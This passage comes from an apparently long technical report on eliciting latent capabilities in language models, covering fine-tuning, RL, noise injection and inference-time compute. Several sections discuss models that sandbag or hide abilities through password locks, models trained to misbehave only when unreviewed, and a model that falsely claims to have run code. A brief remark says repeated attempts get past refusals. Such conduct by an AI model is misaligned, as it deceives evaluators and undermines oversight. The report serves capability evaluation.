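Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock the model with RL, giving it no demonstrations, only a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In one method, expert iteration, they had the model answer 640 problems and fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, repeating this for 50 rounds. In the other, they had the model write two answers to each problem and trained it to prefer the better one, also over several rounds.

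Both recovered most of the lost performance on programming and on explaining mistakes, provided the locked model was already right often enough. They did worse on mathematics, where the model was imitating Pythia-1B and almost never produced a correct solution. If a model is right 10% of the time, 640 attempts contain about 64 correct answers, enough to fill a round of expert iteration. At 0.1%, roughly half the rounds contain no correct answer, and in those rounds the program fine-tunes the model on 64 wrong ones. RL failed altogether on models locked to produce random tokens.

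A few mediocre demonstrations can get RL started. Pythia-1B often reached high scores in fewer steps when it was first fine-tuned on a handful of answers from the stronger Pythia-7B than when it was trained with RL alone. Researchers have also trained a model on as few as 33 of its own recorded attempts at security contests.

#### Harder locks

Fine-tuning created these locks, so it may also be unusually effective at opening them. Greenblatt and colleagues found a hint of this when they trained locked models on the weak model's own poor answers. This should have taught the models nothing, but scores on two of the four tasks rose slightly. They also trained very small models from scratch with the lock in place, on an artificial task of applying simple functions to numbers. Opening those locks took two to four times as much data, though still a small amount. An ability that was deliberately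 trained and then hidden may also be easier to recover than one that a model acquired incidentally and never used.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) made password-locked models that were meant to be harder to unlock. They adapted circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing on chosen inputs, to cause this disruption whenever the password was missing. They compared fine-tuning with better prompts and with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it answers. On multiple-choice questions, prompting alone recovered the ability of both the ordinary and the hardened models, but steering did not. On programming, only fine-tuning recovered the hardened models' ability. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever the tester can do it, which is always possible with open weights.

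At least one method needs neither demonstrations nor rewards. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice et al., 2025) added random noise to the weights of models that were performing below their ability. Noise normally makes a model worse, but it can also disrupt whatever is holding its performance down. It restored the full performance of Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, in a setting where the model underperformed without being instructed to. If noise raises a model's score, that is a warning that the default score is too low. The method helps little when a model is already performing at its full ability and lacks a skill.

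### Competition mathematics with about a thousand solutions

The small-data reasoning results of 2025 came from models in which nobody had hidden any abilities. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model also used for s1, on just 817 problems filtered from tens of millions. The solutions came from people and several AI models. Ye and colleagues favoured solutions that explained the difficult steps at length and often checked their own results.

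The table shows this model's scores after supervised fine-tuning on different sets of solutions. The second test is the set of 500 mathematics problems on which earlier re-tests gave inconsistent baselines.

| Tested by | Training set | Solutions | AIME 2024 | 500 mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | none | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| Ye and colleagues | LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% |
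| Ye and colleagues | OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% |
| Ye and colleagues | NuminaMath, random selection | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | none | 0 | 26.7% | 84.0% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | random selection from the s1 pool | 1,000 | 36.7% | 90.6% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | selection for variety of subject only | 1,000 | 26.7% | 91.2% |
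| Muennighoff and colleagues | the whole s1 pool | 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% |

The two groups' AIME 2024 scores for the model before fine-tuning differ by 10 points. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts at each problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues ran the test once at a setting meant to remove randomness. Using the higher baseline reduces LIMO's gain from about 41 points to about 30, which is still far too large to attribute to noise. The LIMO paper's summary reports an improvement from 6.5% to 57.1%, but 6.5% is the score of the model fine-tuned on NuminaMath, which did worse than the original model.

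#### Training and longer thinking

Muennighoff and colleagues combined their training with "budget forcing". When the model is about to end its reasoning, the program blocks the ending and adds the word "Wait", so the model continues and sometimes corrects a mistake. With up to four such extensions, the trained model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. The original model solved 8, so training accounts for seven of the nine additional problems.

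On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the corresponding scores were 49.0%, 56.6% and 59.6%. These scores don't cleanly separate the effect of training from the effect of forcing, because the demonstrations contain long working and probably taught the model to write longer answers without forcing. But more computation alone did not match the training. The original model still scored below the trained one even when its answer was chosen as the most common of up to 64 attempts.

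A week after releasing s1, the group replaced the Gemini traces with ones from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger open-weight reasoning model, and kept the same 1,000 questions. The new model, s1.1, scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 without forcing. On AIME 2025 it scored 50.0%, compared with 26.7% for s1. Forcing it to think for longer did not raise its score on either edition. Training on better traces had apparently already produced the gains that s1 got from forcing, and it required generating only 1,000 new solutions.

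#### How much careful selection matters

Both groups credit their results to careful selection, and their comparisons partly support this. In LIMO, training on the best-written solutions to 500 problems raised AIME 2024 scores by about 15 points more than training on the worst-written ones. Replacing easy problems with past competition problems added about 16 points. In s1, training on 1,000 examples selected only for variety produced no gain on AIME 2024.

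Some of the other evidence is weaker. The gap between s1 and a version trained on randomly selected examples is four problems out of 30. On the larger set of 500 problems, all the s1 selections scored within 3 points of each other. Training on all 59,000 examples also did about as well as training on the chosen 1,000, but it took 394 GPU-hours instead of seven, so the main benefit of selection there was that training used much less compute.

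*Input-Time Scaling* (2025) reports the opposite ranking. On Qwen2.5-32B, a training set that it labels low-quality beat the LIMO data on all four tests, averaging 68.8% against 61.6%. The margin was at least 10 points on two tests and under 3 points on the other two. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the LIMO data still gave the higher score on the easier mathematics test. A ranking of training sets on one model may not hold for another, and a tester who tries only one set risks underestimating the overhang.

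#### Other base models

The starting model may matter more than the selection of examples. Ye and colleagues trained the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples, and it reached only 10.0% on AIME 2024 and about 60% on the 500 problems. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as the newer model, but its original training included less high-quality mathematics and code. This fits the view that the examples work only if the model already has the knowledge they draw on. However, the two models also differ in other ways, including how Alibaba trained them to follow instructions, and their final scores don't show how much each one gained from the examples.

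Model size also seems to matter. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists s1.1 versions of Qwen models in several sizes. When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested the 7-billion-parameter version, it scored 5.7 points higher than the original model on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 30 points in its developers' own test. The two gains are only roughly comparable because the testing procedures differed, but the same recipe clearly does not add a fixed number of points to every model.

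All of these models come from one family. The LIMO and s1 results show that a small amount of fine-tuning can greatly raise a well-prepared model's scores on competition mathematics. They are much weaker evidence that it would do the same for a family with different training data, or on a subject for which the developer removed most of the relevant text.

### Reinforcement learning on one problem

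In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced the training set to a single problem. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model that Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics. RL on one problem raised its score on the 500-problem set from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average on six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. RL on 1,209 problems, including the chosen one, gave almost the same scores, 73.6% and 35.9%.

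Another problem that worked well on its own concerns the pressure of wind on a sail and comes down to finding the cube root of 2,048. At each training step, the program puts 128 copies of it before the model and collects eight answers to each. The advantage of answer i, which determines how strongly the training encourages or discourages it, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation in the group)

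where rᵢ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards are identical and the group provides no direction for improvement. A useful training problem is therefore one on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

The sail problem met that condition even though its official answer, 12.8, is less accurate than 12.7. Out of 128 attempts, the untrained model gave 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% and 12.8 in 6.3%. If the marker accepts only 12.8, about 40% of the groups of eight attempts contain at least one success to learn from. The method did not work with two of the problems that Wang and colleagues tried, both of which gave the model almost no chance of a reward. Nearly all the others raised the score on the 500 problems by 30 points or more when used alone, so the result does not depend on one particular problem.

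One-example RL reduces the data needed for training, which helps someone who has few problems with known answers, but it still takes substantial computation. The model gave 1,024 answers per step, so by step 1,540 it had answered the same question about 1.6 million times. Wang and colleagues had also trained on all 1,209 candidate problems beforehand to rank them.

Much of the gain from one-example RL may also have little to do with the problem used. Wang and colleagues trained the same model with no reward for correctness, only a term that encourages more varied output, and its score on the 500 problems still rose by 27.4 points, nearly three-quarters of the full 37.6-point gain. They attribute much of the improvement from some single problems, and from the full training set, to fixing the format of the answers. The sail problem produced some improvement beyond that. A better prompt might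 have achieved the formatting gains without any training.

Wang and colleagues report similar results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the small DeepSeek model used in many of the RL claims re-tested in 2025. The Llama result shows that the effect isn't confined to Qwen. The doubts about low baselines in those RL claims apply here too, since 36.0% is a low default score for a model specialised in mathematics.

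### How few parameters need to change

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, limited the number of weights that fine-tuning could adjust. They chose the weights at random and measured the share of the full gain that survived:

recovery = (score with n trained parameters − original score) / (score after full fine-tuning − original score)

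Training just 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training a few thousand to a few tens of thousands recovered 95%. For example, if full fine-tuning raises a model's score from 40% to 80%, a version that reaches 60% has recovered half of the gain. The share recovered follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters grows. This pattern held across several kinds of task, model sizes and model families, including models that reason at length.

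One hundred parameters at 16 bits each take up 200 bytes, about as much as two lines of text. That is too little to hold a body of knowledge about the subject, so nearly everything the improved model used must already have been in its other weights. "Up to half" is the best case, and the remaining gain needed many more parameters. The result also concerns how many weights change, not how many examples the training requires, and finding good values for 50 weights may still take thousands of examples.

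Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test for hidden behaviour by limiting how many parameters fine-tuning can change. They study what a model tends to do, such as ignoring a flaw in a user's argument, rather than what it can do. They train a random fraction of the parameters in a LoRA adapter on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should learn it with fewer trainable parameters than one that doesn't.

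They first tried the method on five small models that they had trained to misbehave only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Fine-tuning 5% of the parameters distinguished these models from well-behaved controls for all five behaviours, while ten kinds of prompting attack failed to do so. The method also worked on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an ordinary released model that sometimes claims to have run code it cannot run. Training 5% of its parameters produced 64% as much of that behaviour as full training did, but 0% as much of two comparison behaviours, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs.

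The fraction of parameters trained has to be in a middle range, because a model learns nothing with too few, while every model learns the behaviour with all of them and the difference disappears. The useful range was usually 3% to 25%. In a typical LoRA addition, that is hundreds of thousands of parameters or more, far above the 10 to 100 in the earlier study, though the two sets of numbers measure different things on different scales. The method also requires examples of the behaviour being looked for, and Kane and colleagues have not established how often it raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour.

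### Ways it fails, and how to notice

Fine-tuning on poor demonstrations can make a model worse. The NuminaMath run used more than 100 times as many solutions as LIMO but lowered the average over ten tests from 49.9% to 32.3%. Mediocre demonstrations are harder to spot because they still raise the score. One sign is that the score levels off near the ability of whoever wrote the demonstrations, even as more are added. Repeating the run with demonstrations from a stronger source, as s1.1 did, shows whether the demonstrations or the model limited the score.

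Technical faults in the training data can make a model look less capable than it is. When Muennighoff and colleagues limited training examples to 4,096 tokens, the limit cut off 74% of them, often before the answer. The resulting model scored 30.0% on AIME 2024 instead of 50.0%, and used about three times as many tokens because few of its training examples were complete. Unusually long answers that never finish are a reason to inspect the training data before interpreting the score.

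When a model overfits, its training loss keeps falling while its score on new questions stalls or drops. With very small training sets, the usual signs of overfitting can be misleading. In the one-example RL runs, the model answered its training problem almost perfectly within 100 steps, but its scores on other problems kept rising for well over a thousand more. After about 1,400 steps, its working on the training problem was a jumble of languages that still contained the correct calculation, yet its answers to test questions remained readable and accurate. A tester who looked only at the training problem would have stopped training too early or discarded a good model.

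Training that raises scores in one subject can also lower them in another. RL on the 1,209 mathematics problems lowered the same small model's score on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, from 48.0% to 42.2%. Training on one of the single problems instead raised the score to 55.8%. Evaluators can detect a 5.8-point loss with a few tests from outside the trained subject.

Fine-tuning can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. Suppose a model solves every problem in a set 20% of the time, so that 16 attempts solve about 97% of them. After training, it always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the rest. Its score with one attempt has doubled, but its score with 16 attempts has dropped from 97% to 40%. Someone with a reliable verifier would be better off with the original model. In a milder version of this pattern, DeepScaleR's 9-point lead almost vanished when each model had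 ten attempts, whereas s1.1-7B's lead grew. Evaluators can detect the problem by comparing pass@k before and after training, at one attempt and at many, or by counting how many different answers the model gives to the same question.

Finally, the model may have learned only the trained format. Evaluators can check for this by testing the same skill with reworded questions, a different answer layout, or another language. LIMO passed a demanding version of this test. Its training set contained no Chinese problems, yet the model's score on a Chinese graduate entrance examination rose from 48.2% to 73.4%. Its score on Minerva, a set of university science and mathematics questions in English, rose only from 41.2% to 44.9%.

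## Giving the model more computation when it answers

Extra inference-time compute adds to the cost of every question, while fine-tuning is a one-time cost. But the extra compute needs no training data, and a user can start using it as soon as the model is running.

### A longer line of reasoning

Each token a reasoning model generates becomes part of the input for the next, so longer reasoning lets it try a second approach or check a calculation. A model has to learn to use longer reasoning this way, which is why OpenAI trained its open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b to work at three levels of effort. The user chooses a level by writing "Reasoning: low", "medium" or "high" in the system prompt. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives these scores for the larger model, in per cent. The model had no tools except where noted.

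| Test | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 72.9 | 91.6 | 97.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 67.1 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5.2 | 8.6 | 14.9 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 85.9 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 24.0 | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus (health conversations) | 90.6 | 90.8 | 89.9 |

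The default reasoning setting is medium, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests, but OpenAI uses high in its main comparisons with other models. Using medium instead would lower the baseline on AIME 2025 by 12.5 points.

The higher settings use far more tokens. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) reports average token counts and scores for gpt-oss-120b across seven tests. The model generated 1,350 tokens and scored 44.3% at low effort; 3,050 tokens and 54.0% at medium; and 13,050 tokens and 60.0% at high. The first step up added about 10 points for 1,700 extra tokens, and the second added about 6 points for 10,000. OpenAI describes the returns on most tasks as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of length adds about the same number of points. In these averages, the gain per doubling fell from about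 8 points to about 3, partly because scores on some tests were already near the maximum.

On some tasks, extra reasoning doesn't help or makes results worse. In the same measurements, scores on a test of scientific programming rose from 40.1% to 42.8%, then fell to 40.8% as reasoning increased further. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation* (2025) had the gpt-oss models estimate how well a set of software tests covered its requirements. Moving gpt-oss-120b from low to high effort raised its average error from 14.0 to 15.8 points and its cost by 41%. *Medmarks* reports that higher effort improved the gpt-oss models' results overall, but that they also wrote more on the questions they got wrong. That could mean that long reasoning causes mistakes, or that the models both write more on hard questions and get them wrong more often.

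### Many independent attempts

The user can also ask the same question many times. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from models that are now out of date. They used the same prompt each time, with a temperature above zero so that the answers differed, and measured pass@k.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in open-source software, the open-weight DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

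One attempt at a SWE-bench problem with the DeepSeek model cost $0.0072. Five attempts cost $0.036 per problem and solved 29.6% of the problems, while a single attempt by GPT-4o cost $0.13 and solved 24.0%. At $0.0072 each, 250 DeepSeek attempts would cost $1.80 per problem.

#### The shape of the curve

For most of their models and tasks, Brown and colleagues could describe the share of problems solved after k attempts with

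success = exp(a · k^b)

where a and b are both negative and differ by model and test. At k = 1 the formula reduces to exp(a), so a sets the score for a single attempt. The other constant, b, determines how quickly further attempts help. With a = −1.4 and b = −0.5:

- k = 1 gives exp(−1.4), or about 0.25
- k = 10 gives exp(−1.4 × 0.316), or about 0.64
- k = 100 gives exp(−1.4 × 0.1), or about 0.87

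The first tenfold increase in attempts adds about 40 points, the second adds 23, and a third would add only 9. The formula fit noticeably poorly for one model on formal proofs. It also approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, so it must eventually overestimate the score on any test that includes a problem the model can never solve.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why the curve flattens so gradually. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance of failing every time therefore shrinks exponentially with k, much faster than the earlier formula implies. The curve flattens gradually because it averages over problems of very different difficulty.

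Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem in half of a test and a 0.1% chance on each of the rest. After ten attempts per problem, it has almost certainly solved the easy half but only 1% of the hard half, for a score of about 50%. After 1,000 attempts, it has solved 63% of the hard half and scores about 82%. Real tests have a range of difficulties. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the overall curve follows a power law with exponent b only if the number of problems with success probability p is proportional to p^(−b−1) near p = 0. For b = −0.5 that is 1/√p, so the test has a concentration of problems that the model almost never solves.

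A tester can use this to forecast the results of many attempts without making 10,000 at each problem. The tester makes fewer attempts, fits a distribution to the success rates and calculates what more attempts would achieve. On artificial data with a known answer, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting the curve directly, but it requires an assumption about the problems whose success rates are too low to observe. The same mathematics applies to refusals. For most of the models that Schaeffer and colleagues examined, the success of repeated attempts to get past refusals also followed a power law, so a refusal rate measured from single requests understates what a persistent user can obtain.

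#### Finding the right answer

Without a reliable verifier, pass@k is only an upper limit on what a user gets, and it can be far too high. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered a set of math word problems, which have no automatic checker, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, a user without the answer key who relied on the best practical method of choosing an answer would have gone from 40.5% correct to 41.4%.

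Unit tests allow automatic checking, but their results can be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In their competitive programming set, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution that the set listed as correct.

More attempts make it more likely that a wrong answer will be accepted. If a wrong program has a 1% chance of passing the tests, 250 independent wrong programs have a 92% chance of producing at least one false pass. A score based on many attempts therefore needs a final check that was not used to choose the answer, such as a second set of unit tests.

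### Majority vote

Majority voting needs no verifier. The user samples n answers and keeps the most common final result, which takes about n times the computation of a single answer. The results have to be short enough to compare, such as numbers or option letters, because two essays or computer programs will almost never match exactly.

Voting works when the model's errors are spread across many different answers. If the right answer appears in 30% of attempts and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, the right answer will almost always win with enough votes. But when the right answer appears in 20% of attempts and one particular wrong answer appears in 30%, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Yet pass@10 for that problem, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is right, is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

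Voting can therefore score no higher than the share of problems on which the model's most frequent answer is correct. In the experiments by Brown and colleagues, the gains from voting levelled off at around 100 samples. Further samples still included rare correct answers, but these never became the most frequent. A reward model, a second model trained to score answers, did not get past this limit, whether it chose the answer alone or weighted the votes.

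A better checker might have picked out the correct answers. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to school mathematics problems and found over 90% of it sound, including on problems the model rarely solved. A checker could therefore, in principle, tell correct answers from wrong ones by their reasoning. The benefit of voting also depends on the subject. In one developer's pre-release tests, voting did not raise scores on biology questions.

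### Propose, check and revise

In a revision loop, the model writes an answer, a checker criticizes it, and the model uses the criticism to write a better one. A loop can revise the prompt instead of the answer, as testers have done with security contests. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a large loop for olympiad mathematics, built around a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model. The loop is copied from the open-weight proof model in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025).

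1. The model writes 128 proofs.
2. A language model checks each proof 64 times, writing an analysis and a rating each time.
3. The program keeps the 32 highest-rated proofs and attaches eight analyses to each, starting with the harshest.
4. The model uses these to write new proofs, four at a time, and the program returns to the second step.

The loop ends after eight rounds, or earlier if the average rating reaches 0.99999 out of 1. If the model writes four revisions of each of the 32 proofs, every round involves 128 proofs and 8,192 checks, so eight rounds would produce over 66,000 proofs and checks for a single problem. To save computation on the easier problems, the researchers limited the loop to two rounds of 32 proofs with 16 checks each, or about 1,100 proofs and checks in total.

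*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that in 2025 Huang and Yang reached the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad by putting publicly available models in a loop of checking and revision. It also describes Nomos, a system that achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam competition by writing many solutions in parallel, scoring them and merging the best, without using feedback to revise them. A medal therefore doesn't show that revision was responsible for the result, since any system that writes thousands of proofs also benefits from the number of attempts.

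#### Revision against the same number of attempts

A fairer comparison gives both methods the same number of attempts. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for gpt-oss-120b on TriMul, a contest to write a fast GPU kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics processor) for a calculation used in predicting protein structures. The best kernel from 25,600 independent attempts ran in 5,352 microseconds. When each attempt could start from an earlier solution, the best kernel from the same number of attempts ran in 2,061 microseconds. The model's weights stayed the same in both cases.

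Those figures come from one run of each method, but repeated runs support the same conclusion. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) averaged three runs of several methods on six mathematical search problems, using open-weight Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. SimpleTES, which refines earlier solutions and reuses the history of its search, beat 25,600 independent attempts on all six problems with both models. The benefit depends on the method's design, though. ShinkaEvolve, which also builds on earlier programs, did worse than independent attempts on two of the six problems with the smaller model.

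In these programming tasks, a computer runs the code and measures the result, but in the olympiad loop a language model judges the proofs. That model may miss the same errors as the model that wrote them, and the loop can then revise a flawed proof until it passes without fixing the flaw. The final score may also be uncertain, because *Nemotron-Cascade 2* used another language model to grade one of its two sets of proofs. A formal proof checker removes the need for a language model to judge the proof, but someone still has to state the problem correctly in the formal language.

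### Training on the problem itself

In a revision loop, the model sees its earlier attempts but isn't trained on them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues developed TTT-Discover, which trains the model by RL while it works on a single problem. Earlier experiments with one training problem were meant to improve the model on other questions, but the only goal here is one excellent solution to the problem at hand. The trained weights can be discarded afterwards.

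#### How TTT-Discover works

A run has 50 steps. At each step, the program picks eight earlier solutions and has gpt-oss-120b write 64 new attempts from each, which makes 512 attempts per step and 25,600 over the run. A computer scores every attempt, and the program then adjusts a LoRA addition to the model's weights before the next step. Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimate the cost at around $500 per problem on a commercial training service, assuming about 16,000 generated tokens per attempt.

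To choose a starting point, the program favours solutions that scored well or led to others that did, and it adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried. The bonus keeps the search from using all its attempts on one early success.

The training rule also differs from ordinary RL, which raises the average reward. A researcher looking for a record cares only about the best attempt, so TTT-Discover gives attempt i a weight of

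wᵢ = exp(β · Rᵢ) / average of exp(β · R) over the group

where R is the reward and β controls how strongly the rule favours the top scores. Training encourages attempts whose weight is above 1 and discourages those below 1. Suppose three attempts earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3. A rule based on the average would treat the middle one as neutral. With β = 2, the weights are about 0.05, 0.35 and 2.60, so training discourages the middle attempt as well and pushes the model towards the best one. The program adjusts β as it goes, since a large value makes early training unstable and a small one stops distinguishing between attempts later on.

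#### What it found

The table compares TTT-Discover with the best earlier human or AI result, and with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model with its weights frozen. The TriMul times come from the contest's official leaderboard, so they differ slightly from the researchers' own timings above.

| Problem | Better result is | Earlier best | Frozen model | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
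| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | lower | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel on an H100, microseconds | lower | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder geometry contest | higher | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder scheduling contest | higher | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
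| Removing noise from single-cell data | higher | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The Erdős problem is to find how evenly one can spread the differences between two sets of whole numbers. Any valid construction proves an upper bound, which a computer can confirm in moments. TTT-Discover lowered the best known bound by 0.000048, which is 16 times the improvement made by AlphaEvolve, the Google system that held the previous record. The model had already beaten that record with its weights frozen, which accounts for over a third of TTT-Discover's improvement.

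Other rows also have caveats. In the geometry contest, the model started from an AI-written program that would have placed fifth, and finished 65 points ahead of the best human entry. On the single-cell data, an outside biologist warned that better scores on the metric might not lead to better biology. TTT-Discover set no record on the second inequality, and it matched the best known result for packing circles into a square. In a second kernel contest, it was not significantly better than the top human entry.

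#### Training against search

TTT-Discover beat independent sampling on every row of the table, but independent sampling is a weak baseline. Against OpenEvolve, an open-source search program that builds on earlier solutions with a frozen model, it led by only 0.71 to 0.70 on the single-cell task. On the first inequality, it reached 1.50287, compared with 1.50719 for OpenEvolve. TTT-Discover had an advantage in this comparison too, because OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many of its attempts ran out of space before the model finished.

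Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated the effects on the TriMul kernel by removing one part of the method at a time.

| Method | Best kernel, microseconds |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts, frozen model | 5,352 |
| Training, but no reuse of earlier solutions | 5,274 |
| Reuse of earlier solutions, but no training | 2,061 |
| Reuse, with training on the average reward | 1,986 |
| Reuse, with training on the best rewards | 1,203 |

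Training achieved almost nothing unless the model could build on earlier solutions, and even then, ordinary RL added little. The large gain came from combining the reuse of earlier solutions with a training rule that rewards the best attempts. These results come from single runs on one task, and the researchers acknowledge that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

The three-run averages from Feng and colleagues are less favourable to training. With an 8-billion-parameter model, TTT-Discover beat SimpleTES, which searches with a frozen model, on all six mathematical problems. But it scored lower on both collections of single-cell data, with 0.684 against 0.696 on one and 0.647 against 0.712 on the other. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it did better than SimpleTES on single-cell data but worse on one of the mathematical problems. A tester who has the resources for both methods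 should try both when estimating the overhang.

#### The successors of October 2026

*Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents Guidance-TTT, a method that trains a small model to suggest changes in ordinary language while a larger frozen model writes the code. It divides the work this way because training a 120-billion-parameter model is expensive, and because a good idea earns no reward if its code has a bug. Each run makes 3,840 attempts, about 15% as many as TTT-Discover.

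On a puzzle about packing irregular pieces, the method scored 83.2 for about $120 with gpt-oss-120b writing the code, while TTT-Discover scored 83.7 for about $283. Using GLM-5.2, a stronger model, as the frozen code-writer raised the score to 91.9, above the best human result of 89.1. When the small adviser model was frozen too, the pair still scored 84.9. Training the adviser therefore added 7 points, and replacing the code-writer added almost 9. On the TriMul kernel, training an 8-billion-parameter adviser cut the time by only 2%, from 1,257 to 1,226 microseconds.

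Jiang and colleagues also timed TTT-Discover's published kernel again, and it took 1,262 microseconds in their software environment, compared with 1,161 on the leaderboard. Their own best kernel took 1,129 microseconds, and the leading public entry they included took 1,128. The difference of about 100 microseconds between environments is far larger than the gaps at the top of the table, so the ranking is meaningful only if every kernel runs on the same machine with the same software.

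CURIO, the method of Feng and colleagues, addresses a different weakness, which is that a rule strongly favouring high scores may lead the model to abandon a promising approach because its first versions perform poorly. CURIO adds a small network that predicts how the model's internal state will change with each token. Training gives a bonus when the model chooses a token other than its most likely one and the resulting change is hard to predict. The method beat TTT-Discover on five of the six mathematical problems at every model size and tied on the sixth. Its largest gain was with a 235-billion-parameter model on a matrix construction problem, where the score rose from 0.785 to 0.928.

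Feng and colleagues publish averages but not the spread between runs, so it is hard to tell whether the smaller gains are real. For most tasks, they also used whichever bonus size had worked best on that task. This gives CURIO a slight advantage in the comparison with TTT-Discover, which has no such bonus to tune.

### Where more computation stops helping

Reasoning cannot supply facts that the model never learned. At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b scores 91.7% on AIME 2025, close to the larger gpt-oss-120b's 92.5%. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, which depend more on knowledge, it scores 71.5% against the larger model's 80.1%. Tools can close part of such a gap. They raised the smaller model's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 10.9% to 17.3%, which is higher than the larger model's score without tools.

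Repeated attempts have the same limit. Brown and colleagues tested the Pythia models on competitive programming and got no correct solutions in 10,000 attempts at each problem, perhaps because the models had seen little code in training. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate on any given problem is probably below 0.03%. More attempts might succeed, but fine-tuning on relevant material is likely to be a better use of the budget.

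A very small model in the same family, with 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% to 57% on mathematics problems when given 10,000 tries at each. This gain may overstate the model's hidden ability, because the marking covered only the final answer, and many of the answers are short numbers that a model can hit by luck in that many tries. Brown and colleagues checked the working of a much stronger model on easier problems, so their result doesn't rule out guessing here.

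Extra attempts also help less when they resemble one another. If a model misreads a question the same way every time, a hundred samples won't help, and a checker that misreads it the same way will accept the wrong answer. Raising the temperature varies the wording but not necessarily the ideas. Feng and colleagues found that CURIO's programs generally differed more from one another than TTT-Discover's did, but their measure compares the code's length and characters, so it can't show whether the strategies differed.

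Training during the task requires a graded score rather than a pass-or-fail check. TTT-Discover works on problems with a continuous score, such as running time, where a slightly better attempt earns a slightly higher reward. As with other RL, if answers can only be right or wrong, the model learns nothing when every attempt fails. Yuksekgonul and colleagues name problems with only right or wrong answers as the most important direction for further work.

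Finally, the prompt, reasoning and program must all fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. OpenAI built gpt-oss-120b for about 131,000 tokens, but the service Yuksekgonul and colleagues used allowed only 32,768. They usually stopped the model's reasoning when the prompt and reasoning together reached 26,000 tokens, to leave space for the program. Someone who runs the weights on their own hardware could allow more, so the published results may understate what the method can do with this model.

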